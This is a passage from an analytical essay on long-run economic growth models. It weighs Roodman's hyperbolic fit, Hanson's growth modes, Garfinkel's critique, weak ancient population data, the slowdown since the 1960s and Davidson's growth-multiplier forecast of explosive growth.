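Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. Two start in 10,000 BCE, and two go back to 1 million BCE using three rough population estimates from the ecologist Edward Deevey. In each pair, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses mostly one figure per decade.

| Start of series | Figures after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Chance of no explosion, from the start |
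|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

B is well above zero in all four samples, so the finding that growth accelerated over the long run does not depend on which sample is used. The date is more sensitive to the sample, since switching between annual and ten-yearly figures in the shorter series moves it by 26 years, about three times the standard error of the preferred estimate.

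One argument for the ten-yearly figures is that output since 1950 may have fluctuated around a trend, with booms tending to bring slower growth afterwards. Annual data pick up this pattern, which Roodman thinks makes growth appear to respond less to the size of output than it does in the long run. But he points out that a correct model of this kind should need no adjustment for the spacing of the data. The large difference between the annual and ten-yearly results is therefore a sign that the model is missing something, and choosing the ten-yearly figures hides the problem without solving it.

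The last column shows how much the starting point matters. When the data begin a million years ago, the best-fitting model implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. Roodman ran 99 simulated histories from that point, and only one grew explosively within 250,000 years. He suggests that takeoff may really have been unlikely, and that people can study it only because it happened. Alternatively, the model may be badly incomplete, partly because a single variable cannot reproduce the way population and income held each other in check for so long. He also doubts that the same parameters can apply before and after language. The second explanation seems to me much more likely to deserve attention, since Roodman himself says the model is surely incomplete.

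Errors in the ancient figures make less difference if they are all in the same direction. In one test, Roodman cut the oldest estimates to about 37% of their original value, with smaller cuts for later ones. B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. When he instead multiplied the oldest estimates by 2.7, B rose to 0.62 and the year moved to 2043. These tests shift the early part of the series up or down, so they reveal little about the effect of errors in its shape, which most doubts about the ancient figures concern.

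De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman stopped his own there for the comparison. The model then gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031 with Roodman's data, and 0.517 and 2022 with De Long's. De Long's date is earlier despite the lower B, probably because his allowance for better goods makes growth since 1800 faster. When Roodman used his own data up to 2019, the model's median explosion year was 2047, sixteen years later than with his data up to 2000.

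Roodman also fitted the model to other series, which it suits less well. For world population, B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and the median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The later fall in fertility, which Roodman's data cover up to 2019, is a more likely reason for the lower B than the bias of least squares, which is too small to explain most of the gap. For income per person, B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, his stand-in for the richest economies. Both fits are poor, since the typical simulated history that begins in 10,000 BCE has exploded by about 6600 BCE. The model assumes that a single quantity feeds its own growth, which makes little sense for income per person because people invest total output, not an average.

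### How well the model fits

When Roodman runs 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is less impressive than it sounds, because he had fitted the model to the same figures and the simulations vary widely. In one set of twenty, one economy explodes before 3000 BCE and others have not by 5000 CE.

A stricter test finds the percentile of each figure in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous figure. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one should not help to predict the next. With annual data, the model fails on both counts. With ten-yearly data, the spread is acceptable, though Roodman suspects that the smaller sample merely makes failure harder to detect. Consecutive percentiles also still tend to be similar, with high ones during the industrial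 revolution and low ones in recent decades. The equation captures the general acceleration but misses long periods of faster or slower growth, which a forecast for the next thirty years would need to predict.

### What the probability of explosion leaves out

The figure of 10⁻⁶⁹ is valid only if the equation is correct. Roodman's simulations include random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters but not, as he explains in a footnote, uncertainty about the structure of the model. The same applies to his 95% range for the explosion year, 2047 plus or minus 16 years.

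This omission matters far more than anything the simulations include. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the equation will keep describing the world economy. The equation then adds 20 percentage points to their probability of explosive growth. It would add almost exactly as much if the model's chance of no explosion were one in a thousand instead of 10⁻⁶⁹. For the other 80%, they have to estimate the chance of explosive growth from other evidence, such as what AI can do and what limits growth.

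The equation must also fail at some point, because it eventually yields infinite output, which is impossible. A fit to past data cannot show how far growth would accelerate before then. Roodman offers 2047 as an outside view to weigh against the inside view. He does not ask readers to adopt it as a forecast or presume that the outside view should take precedence.

### Many inputs and the assumption of steady growth

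Roodman takes the equation seriously despite its impossible ending because standard growth theory leads to something very similar. His larger model has five inputs:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is human capital and R is natural resources, which Roodman holds fixed at first. Each of the other four receives a share of output, adjusted for the level of technology, and loses a constant percentage a year. The economy invests 25% of output in capital, 20% in keeping people alive and raising children, 4% in education and 2.5% in research, which are roughly present-day shares. As technology improves, discoveries become harder (φ is −0.5), and parents shift some of their spending from having more children to educating the ones they have.

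Roodman gives two versions of this economy the same starting population and almost the same amounts of everything else. Technology, capital and human capital start at 0.03117 units each in the first version and 0.03107 in the second. This 0.3% difference is enough that the first economy stagnates for centuries and then explodes around 1800, while the second never escapes poverty. Roodman chose the first economy's starting value so that the explosion would come around that date.

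The algebra shows that this is typical. When output affects every input, constant positive growth requires the parameters to balance exactly, and almost any other values make growth rates rise without limit or sink until the inputs are simply decaying. With the weights above, the condition that makes a constant level of output unstable reduces to

0.9 + 0.1φ > 0

which holds for any φ above −9. When Roodman adapted a well-known study of falling research productivity in the United States, he got a φ of about −3. So ideas can become much harder to find without making this economy stable, as long as greater output still leads to more people, more capital and more research. In rich countries it has stopped leading to more people, which is the weakest point in applying the model to the present.

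If technology improves at a constant rate, as Solow assumed, growth becomes stable. The remaining inputs then have at most constant returns to scale, so the feedback is too weak to accelerate growth.

The economist Charles Jones suggested a more natural explanation for steady growth, that a population growing at a constant rate supplies ever more researchers. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the theory, but it does not show that growth is about to accelerate. Two centuries of steady growth in the leading economy are also evidence that growth could stay steady, even if economists cannot fully explain why it has.

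### The simulation that ends in collapse

In the last simulation, Roodman lets natural resources change. They start plentiful, renew at 0.1% a year and shrink as production uses them up. Everything else is the same as in the simulation where the economy exploded around 1800. At first the resources slowly increase, which makes the takeoff happen about a thousand years earlier. Then production grows so fast that it exhausts them, and output falls to zero almost at once.

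Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, and the result depends on some severe assumptions. The formula multiplies resources by the other inputs, so output must fall to zero when resources run out, however much technology and capital the economy has. People in the simulation also keep investing the same shares of output and doing the same damage per unit of it as resources disappear. Real societies could conserve, find substitutes or switch to other sources of energy, though they might not do so in time.

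In the simulation, adding one realistic constraint removes the infinite output but keeps the long acceleration before it, so predicting infinite output doesn't make the model worthless. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, but the same feedback can drive output down if growth destroys something the economy needs.

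## Whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps

Roodman's equation treats the farming and industrial revolutions as parts of one long acceleration. Many economic historians think instead that the industrial revolution changed how economies grow. The disagreement affects forecasts of the next speed-up. If growth has accelerated steadily, extending the curve gives a date for it. If growth has risen in a few jumps, the past gives at best a rough idea of how often jumps happen, and if it has jumped only once, there may be no pattern to extend.

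### The rival histories and what they predict

The case for continuous acceleration relies on Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas, which makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports roughly this pattern in De Long's output series. On this account, another speed-up would be normal if the loop still works.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the past two million years into separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He revised the paper in 2000. His preferred version combines an old way of growing, with output x, and a new one, with output y, in the formula

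output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because the two competed for the same land and workers, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, because each helped the other. The table gives the fitted eras from the May 2000 version.

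| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

Hanson had no earlier economy to compare with hunting, so he used the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. If growth speeds up in the next mode by as much as it did in the shift to hunting, farming or industry, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The start date of the next mode is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120.

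The formula fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has at most three. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, his preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred version also implies growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020, when the old and new modes should contribute equally, whereas output in Roodman's series grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The projected doubling time of about two weeks relies on three speed-ups, one of which concerns brains rather than economies.

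Other economists model a single change around the industrial revolution. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's model, people can produce goods with an old method that needs land or a new one that doesn't. Both methods slowly improve, but at first the new one is too unproductive to be worth using, and population growth absorbs any gains from the old one. Once the new method becomes profitable, firms adopt it and incomes start to rise. Families play a larger role in Oded Galor and David Weil's model, where a growing population speeds up technical progress until education becomes valuable, and parents then have fewer children and educate them more.

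Galor and Weil's model includes the effect of population on new ideas, and it can produce a long build-up before the change. In both models, though, the economy ends in steady growth. Getting another speed-up requires adding something new, such as machines that can replace workers.

### How Roodman's model handles the industrial revolution

Roodman's model includes random shocks, so he could test whether the industrial revolution was just a large one. He fitted the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and found that actual output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of the predicted range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high compared with predictions based only on earlier data.

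A single result at the 95th percentile is weak evidence against Roodman's model, since a series with 36 figures should contain one or two by chance. Several high results in a row are stronger evidence, because the model assumes that each shock is independent of the last. Roodman accepted this in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He wrote that his model could not explain the uneven pace of acceleration as noise, and that growth may be "best seen as episodic".

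### Garfinkel's search for earlier acceleration

Garfinkel wanted to know whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Everyone agrees that it rose afterwards, so only the earlier period can distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump. He fitted the equation

growth rate of population = a × P^b

where P is world population. The exponent b plays the same role as Roodman's B, and Kremer's theory puts it at 1.

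Garfinkel started with the estimates for 10,000 BCE, added later ones step by step, and found that b did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1, but the top of the range is close to the 0.56 that Roodman found for population. The test therefore did not detect acceleration in the data up to 1700, but it did not rule it out.

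The result also depends on how much each estimate counts. When Garfinkel weighted the estimates by the length of time they covered, b was above zero for most of the period, mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, the acceleration again became undetectable until roughly the industrial revolution.

He also explained why a good fit to the whole series proves little. If a world had no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, a regression on its history would give a b well above zero, even though growth had jumped only once. Roodman objected that a careful statistician would notice the mistake, because the wrong equation leaves errors that follow a pattern, and Kremer had checked for such patterns. This is a good defence of Kremer's method, but it is less helpful to Roodman's own model, because that model's errors do follow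 a pattern.

Garfinkel then looked at archaeological estimates of regional populations, which researchers make by counting remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. In most of their graphs, population grows in a short burst, often around the start of intensive farming, and in many it then stays flat or falls. This looks more like jumps than smooth acceleration. But Garfinkel based this on looking at published graphs, without statistical analysis, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that the data provide almost no evidence on the question.

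He concluded that people know very little about growth before modern times, and therefore have less reason to expect a future explosion than the smooth curve suggests. In a later comment he said he leaned towards a single change around the industrial revolution, partly because most of the prominent economic historians he had read favoured it. He also argued that farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which limited how much each person could produce until coal removed the limit.

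### The replies

Paul Christiano, whose doubling test defines slow takeoff, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to measure acceleration. The population estimates in Roodman's series show how sensitive the result is:

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% |
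| 252 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.041% | 0.037% |

With the original figure, growth speeds up by about 70%. If the true population was half as large again, growth slows down slightly.

Christiano nevertheless thought continuous acceleration more likely. A series of separate exponentials needs more parameters, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also distrusted long lists of what made modern economies different. If seven things changed, they would probably have changed at different times, and the result would look gradual. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same acceleration after 1500. Part of that growth also came from the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia, which was a one-off event.

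Garfinkel accepted Roodman's complaint that he had focused too much on whether b equals 1. Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that growth comes in episodes, all of them in the past. This is a large concession because that possibility, if true, would remove the historical reason to expect another speed-up.

The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that total output can hide progress in a small sector. A large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected the total, because most of the economy was farming. Invention could therefore have accelerated gradually while measured output rose suddenly.

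Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about 5 percentage points to overall growth when it makes up a tenth of the total, and about 10 a year or two later. A new growth mode could arrive without a fast takeoff by his test, because the rest of the economy would at first dilute its effect on overall growth.

### The quality of the ancient figures

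Kremer and Roodman both took most of their early population figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2023) argued that many of these figures are little more than guesses and that statistical results based on them are unreliable.

The working-paper version, Guinnane (2021), gives many examples. The atlas has figures for Burma back to 400 BCE, although the evidence it cites begins with a count of houses in 1783. Population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries with figures for both dates. Its figures for Kenya and Uganda are identical until 1800. Before 1900, Afghanistan always has half as many people as Iran, because McEvedy and Jones had no useful data for Afghanistan and thought the two countries were similar.

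McEvedy and Jones also let their expectations influence the world total, defending their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Whether growth sped up in the table above depends on that figure. Guinnane takes them to mean growth at a constant rate. If he is right, their guesses may be as likely to hide an early acceleration as to create a false one, so the problem does not clearly favour either side.

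Such guesses tend to be smoother than real history. In the atlas, the population of England and Wales grows by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who worked backwards from the 1841 census using births and deaths, found that the population shrank by 0.07% a year.

This smoothness makes a fitted curve look better than it is. If an author draws a line through five guesses and reads twenty values off it, another smooth curve will probably pass close to all twenty. A regression that treats the twenty values as independent will also report a standard error about half as large as it should be, because there are only five pieces of information. Roodman refused to use the population figures in HYDE, the climate-modelling database, partly because interpolation adds false information in this way. But the early income figures he interpolated from population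 have the same weakness.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries. Some country errors cancel out in a world total, but those that McEvedy and Jones copied from one country to another do not. Switching to another source may not help much. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, compares six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

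Ancient population estimates can support very different histories. Nielsen (2015) divided the past 12,000 years into three periods of hyperbolic growth, with transitions from 500 BCE to 500 CE and from 1200 to 1400, and concluded that population had never stagnated. His history includes both acceleration and breaks, but the ancient estimates are too weak to show whether those breaks are real.

### Five isolated regions

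Kremer's comparison of isolated societies avoids the problem of fitting a curve to world data. About 12,000 years ago, rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut some groups off from each other. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes how Kremer treated this separation as a natural experiment.

He compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. They rank in that order both by early population, for which he used land area as a proxy, and by technology in 1500. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120.

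Five cases cannot show that population was the cause. A larger region also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, so it might advance further even if population made no difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether progress was smooth. Hanson suggested that larger economies may get more chances to discover a new growth mode, which would produce the same ranking even if growth came in jumps.

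Population size is a poor guide to invention within the Old World. Garfinkel noted that China had about thirty times as many people as Britain during the industrial revolution and was similarly advanced, yet Britain produced far more of the important inventions. Christiano replied that a difference of a few centuries is small on a scale of ten thousand years, and that China might well have industrialised later by itself. This reply defends the long-run theory, but it also means the theory can't be used to date a change to within a few centuries, which is too imprecise for a forecast about this century.

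### What is left without smooth acceleration

Karnofsky had used Roodman's projection in his "most important century" essays, and on 15 July 2021 he considered how much depended on it in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. His best guess was that the past fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data disproved this, he would replace Roodman's projection with something like Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic speed-up this century. He admitted that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

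Two of his other arguments would still hold, though less strongly. Most growth models predict explosive growth if AI can do both research and production, regardless of what happened in ancient times. Growth has also risen enormously since the farming era, whether gradually or in jumps, so a forecast of another rise should not require unusually strong evidence.

The argument from growth models is the stronger of the two because it does not need ancient data. Hanson's projection is a poor replacement for Roodman's because it rests on even fewer events. Karnofsky also does not consider in his note whether the industrial revolution was the last jump.

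Davidson begins with a more modest position he calls the "ignorance story". Income per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, while world output has accelerated over ten thousand years. Without a good explanation of either trend, he would neither expect nor rule out explosive growth by 2100. He gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and to the long acceleration for distant dates.

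This attitude does not provide a probability, and simple ways of estimating one give very different results. Suppose that growth has sped up twice in the last 12,000 years, with farming and with industry. That is one speed-up every 6,000 years, or a chance of under 2% in any century. But output doubled only about fifteen and a half times over the same period, so there was one speed-up for about every eight doublings. At 3% annual growth, output doubles more than four times in a century, which raises the chance of a speed-up to about 40%.

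One commenter on Garfinkel's essay traced much of Garfinkel's disagreement with Christiano to whether they counted by years or by doublings of the economy. Garfinkel's regressions gave every year the same weight, whereas Christiano expected growth to change after some number of doublings. Counting by doublings makes sense if a growing economy keeps getting new chances to change, but that assumption is much of what the theory of continuous acceleration was supposed to establish.

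## The slowdown since the 1960s

The ancient data may never show whether growth accelerated smoothly, but the much better modern data show that it has stopped accelerating. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. World output has kept growing, but its growth rate has not risen since about 1968. Anyone who extends the long-run curve into this century has to explain why growth departed from it and whether it is likely to return.

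### The day population was to become infinite

Von Foerster and colleagues had set 13 November 2026 as the date when world population would become infinite. On that day the world had more than 8 billion people, up from about 3 billion in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was von Foerster's birthday.

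With their B of about 1, each doubling should take half the time left before the final date. By that rule, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). On such a curve, a population of 3 billion in 1960 would have reached about 18 billion in 2016 and more than 200 billion at the start of 2026.

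The world's population is growing at about 1% a year. If it were going to become infinite in 2032, the latest year allowed by the paper's margin of error of five and a half years, it would already be growing at about 18% a year.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but this was true only of total population. The growth rate had stopped following the equation long before. In 1968 the equation implied growth of 1.7% a year and actual growth was 2.1%, so population was running ahead of the prediction. Actual growth then slowed while predicted growth rose, and the predicted total caught up with the actual total in the early 1990s.

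The slowdown would not have surprised von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed von Foerster's paper with him, recalls that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population. He wanted humanity to limit its own numbers before finite resources did. In the end, people chose to have fewer children.

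### The gap in world output

Income per person did not grow fast enough to make up for the effect of slower population growth on output. The table applies the hyperbolic growth formula, 1 / (B × the years left), to two of Roodman's fits, leaving out the random shocks.

| Year | Growth on the path fitted to data up to 2000 (B = 0.595, infinite in 2031) | Growth on the path fitted to data up to 2019 (B = 0.55, infinite in 2047) |
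|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 14% | 6.5% |
| 2026 | 34% | 8.7% |

In Roodman's series, output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. In 2021, Davidson put the current rate at about 3%. Growth would have had to almost triple in the next five years to reach the 2047 path, and it came nowhere near doing so.

The 2031 path is a better test of the equation as a forecast, because the later date already reflects the slow growth of 2000 to 2019.

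Roodman's percentile test, which predicts each figure from earlier data only, makes the model's error look smaller. Davidson reports that output fell between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the predictions in 1980, and between the 20th and 30th in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019. If the shocks were independent, the chance of four results in a row below the 30th percentile would be 0.8%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody chose to test these four results before seeing them.

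The percentiles are also mild, and understate how badly the curve has done, because the model makes the modern economy too erratic. Its typical yearly shock of about 10% adds up to about 30% over nine years (10% × √9). An economy that grows 3 percentage points a year slower than expected for nine years ends up only about a quarter smaller, which is within that range.

### Richer people stopped having more children

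Scott Alexander gave the best-known explanation in "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. The singularity here is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Alexander labels the essay very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

He illustrates the feedback between people and ideas with an island that has enough coconuts for 100 people. The population stays at 100 until somebody finds a better way to grow coconuts or learns to fish. It then grows, and the larger population makes more discoveries. In the twentieth century, couples began having fewer children than they could feed. This demographic transition cut the connection between output and population.

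Slate Star Codex plots how long the world economy took to double at different times. The doubling times fall along a rough line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stop falling around 1960. Alexander thinks the industrial revolution barely disturbed this line but changed where the gains went. Output began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so the surplus became higher income. Machines partly made up for the shortfall in people, but "tractors can't invent things", so the number of inventors no longer kept pace with output.

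Alexander admits that this depends on heavily transformed graphs and on ignoring many outliers. For income per person, he removes the periods when income fell. The claim that the industrial revolution was no break depends on those graphs, but the general mechanism doesn't, since it is the same feedback that Kremer proposed.

Output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, so the fall in population growth since 1968 directly lowered output growth by about 1 percentage point. In 2019 output was growing nearly 3 points more slowly than on the 2047 path. Most of that gap must therefore have come from slower growth in income per person, which in these models depends on the supply of new ideas.

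Falling world fertility cannot explain why the rate of new ideas stopped rising in the 1960s, because fewer births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of researchers until the 1990s. Alexander partly anticipates this objection, noting that most inventions come from a few advanced countries whose populations levelled off earlier.

### Why both 1880 and 1960 are defensible

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when fertility began to fall in rich countries even though incomes were rising. After that, more output made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population. Only capital and technology still increased with output, and in Davidson's account they could not make growth accelerate by themselves.

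Data from the leading economies fit this date. Davidson looked at output and income per person in the United States, England and France. Growth clearly accelerates in data starting in 1700 or 1800, but data starting around 1900 show very little sign of acceleration. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every figure after 1870 was below the median prediction. The model is a poor fit for that series, so the French result is only weak additional evidence.

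World output kept accelerating for longer because poorer countries were catching up. Suppose rich countries produce half of the world's output and always grow at 3% a year. If the other half speeds up from 1% to 5%, world growth rises from 2% to 4% with no change in the leading economies. Once the poorer countries have caught up, world growth falls back to 3%. Catch-up can therefore hide a slowdown in the leading economies for decades.

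Population also kept accelerating outside the rich countries, because better medicine, sanitation and food production had cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates remained high. The 1960s are the right date for the slowdown in total world population growth, but 1880 is the better date for the supply of ideas if rich countries produced most of them.

The choice of date affects how serious the slowdown looks. Davidson estimates that world output has been off the accelerating trend for about 50 years and grew 5.4-fold in that time. The leading economies have been off it for about 120 years, and their output grew 10- to 15-fold over that period. Their longer departure from the trend is harder to attribute to chance, especially since they were spending a growing share of their income on research.

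### Whether ideas became harder to find

Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because research became less productive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this for the United States in 2020. Davidson summarises their result with the equation

Ȧ = A^φ · X

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount it improves in a year, and X is research effort, such as the number of scientists. Dividing by A gives the percentage rate of progress, X / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, a constant rate of progress requires more and more research.

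Bloom and colleagues put φ at −2.1 for the whole economy, using about 80 years of data. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much research to keep progress going at the same rate. This agrees with what happened in the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and income per person grew no faster than before. The increase is much smaller in some fields, such as computer hardware, where they found a φ of 0.8 and a doubling of performance requires only about 15% more research.

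Davidson tested this explanation against the demographic one by changing one condition at a time in several growth models. If research productivity had fallen as steeply as Bloom and colleagues measured, but population had kept responding to output, growth would have continued to accelerate through the twentieth century. If the demographic transition had happened but research productivity had fallen much less steeply, acceleration would still have ended. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition was the crucial factor, but accepted that it is reasonable to remain unsure.

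The first half of Davidson's result can be checked by hand. Suppose population grows until income is back at subsistence, and natural resources have a weight of β in production. Doubling technology then allows population to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). In Roodman's larger model, β is 0.1, so the factor is about a thousand, far above the 8.6 needed to offset harder research. With β at one third, closer to a farming economy, population grows only 8-fold and growth slows slightly. This half of the result therefore requires an economy that does not depend heavily on land.

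If population grows at a constant rate n, regardless of output, and a fixed share of people do research, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1 − φ). As long as φ is below 1, a higher φ makes growth faster but does not make it accelerate.

This changes if research needs equipment as well as people, because a richer society can buy more equipment. With a standard weight of one third for capital, and research effort proportional to output, growth accelerates even with a fixed population if φ is above about −0.5. The measured value, −2.1, is well below that. In this version of the model, acceleration needed either a growing population or easier research, and the twentieth century had neither. The demographic transition is still the better explanation of the timing, because it can be dated, but Davidson's test does not show that the decline in research productivity is irrelevant.

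The test is also limited, whatever numbers are chosen, because it shows only what would have happened if these models are correct, and all of them already assume that ideas drive growth.

### A pause like earlier ones

Roodman allows that the slowdown may be a "century-scale pause". He points out that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

Davidson compared the current slowdown with two earlier ones. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, output grew more slowly than in the previous thousand years and increased only 1.7-fold. Between 1200 and 1400, it did not increase. The current slowdown is much shorter than either, but the economy has grown far more during it.

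Only the second measure suits a hyperbolic theory, because in such a theory the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, not on the date. With a B of 0.55, a 1.7-fold expansion should raise the growth rate by about a third, and a 5.4-fold expansion should multiply it by about 2.5. By this measure, the present slowdown is the largest of the three, so the earlier recoveries are weak evidence about whether growth will recover from this one.

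Someone could reply that the leading economies advance in spurts and poorer countries catch up in between. Davidson thinks a smooth curve for world output would then be a surprising coincidence. The curve would also be useless for predicting when the next spurt will come, since it might be far off or never happen.

### Starting from today's growth rate

Part of the error in Roodman's forecast comes from treating each shock as independent of the last. After a slow period, his model predicts that growth will return immediately to the curve.

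Davidson built a "growth multiplier" model to correct this. It divides history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold and calculates the average growth rate in each. It then divides each rate by the one before to get a list of multipliers. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, for example, the multiplier is 1.5. To project the future, the model multiplies the latest growth rate by a multiplier drawn at random from the list, and repeats. A slow period therefore lowers growth in every later period.

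In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. In a simplified version of the model without the random draws, growth stays at 3.5% for one more doubling and then rises by 40% with each further doubling. The doublings take about 20, 14, 10, 8, 5.5, 4 and 3 years, and growth passes 30% after about 65 years, in the mid-2080s.

Davidson's full model gives a median date of 2082 for the first year of explosive growth, compared with 2043 in Roodman's. Davidson's 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, so his model barely narrows down the date.

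Davidson also gave older data less weight, since they may be less informative about the modern economy. A discount of 0.9 multiplies a figure's weight by 0.9 for each halving of output going back in time. The table shows how much discounting delays the median date when each period is a 1.6-fold or a twofold expansion.

| Discount | Weight of the 1820 figure, compared with 2000 | Delay with 1.6-fold periods | Delay with twofold periods |
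|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.85 | 38% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 26% | 46 years | 19 years |

With his preferred settings of 1.6-fold periods and a discount of 0.9, the model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Without a discount, changing the length of the periods moves the median by about ten years in either direction.

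Davidson regards a discount of 0.8 or lower as unreasonable because it gives too much weight to the last 50 years. With the steepest discount he tried, the delay reaches 190 years. But someone who thinks the demographic transition permanently changed how economies grow has good reason to rely mostly on recent data. So the claim that explosive growth by 2100 still has a substantial chance after the sensitivity tests assumes part of what is in dispute. Similarly, in a separate test, Roodman's model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a better than even chance with data from 1300 onwards, but not with data from 1600 onwards.

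The multipliers also come mostly from centuries when higher output still led to larger populations, and the model does not correct for the end of that link. Davidson recommends a further delay for anyone who expects growth to speed up only once AI can replace workers. If that is three decades away, the median moves to about 2110. He thinks the model is otherwise too cautious, since growth should return at least partway to its old trend. If such AI arrives, he would put the best estimate between his model's and Roodman's.

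### What is left of the trend

The last sixty years refute von Foerster's equation as a law of population. They are also strong evidence against any claim that the growth rate of output rises with its size regardless of what happens to population. Four low figures could be noise in Roodman's model, but only because the model exaggerates the noise. More than a century of steady growth in the leading economies is much harder to explain as noise. The most defensible version of the trend applies only where more output leads to more people, or to more of anything else that can produce ideas.

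This version is convenient for anyone who expects explosive growth, because it treats a failed prediction as evidence about when the theory applies. But the broken link is more than a guess made to save the curve, since fertility fell in rich countries decades before anyone fitted these equations, and Kremer's theory gives a reason why that should matter. Still, the slowdown removes any basis for using the curve to predict when explosive growth will happen.

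The explanations also imply different futures, so the coming decades should help to distinguish them. If the slowdown is only a pause, acceleration would resume without any new substitute for human researchers. If catch-up by poorer countries has been sustaining world growth, that growth should fall towards the frontier rate as they catch up. If income growth depends on a growing number of researchers, it should slow along with population growth, which the United Nations expects to fall considerably this century. Under this demographic explanation, growth can accelerate again only if something other than people starts doing the research, and the Slate Star Codex post ends by suggesting that AI could once again turn money into researchers.

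## Why AI that replaces workers speeds up growth in the models

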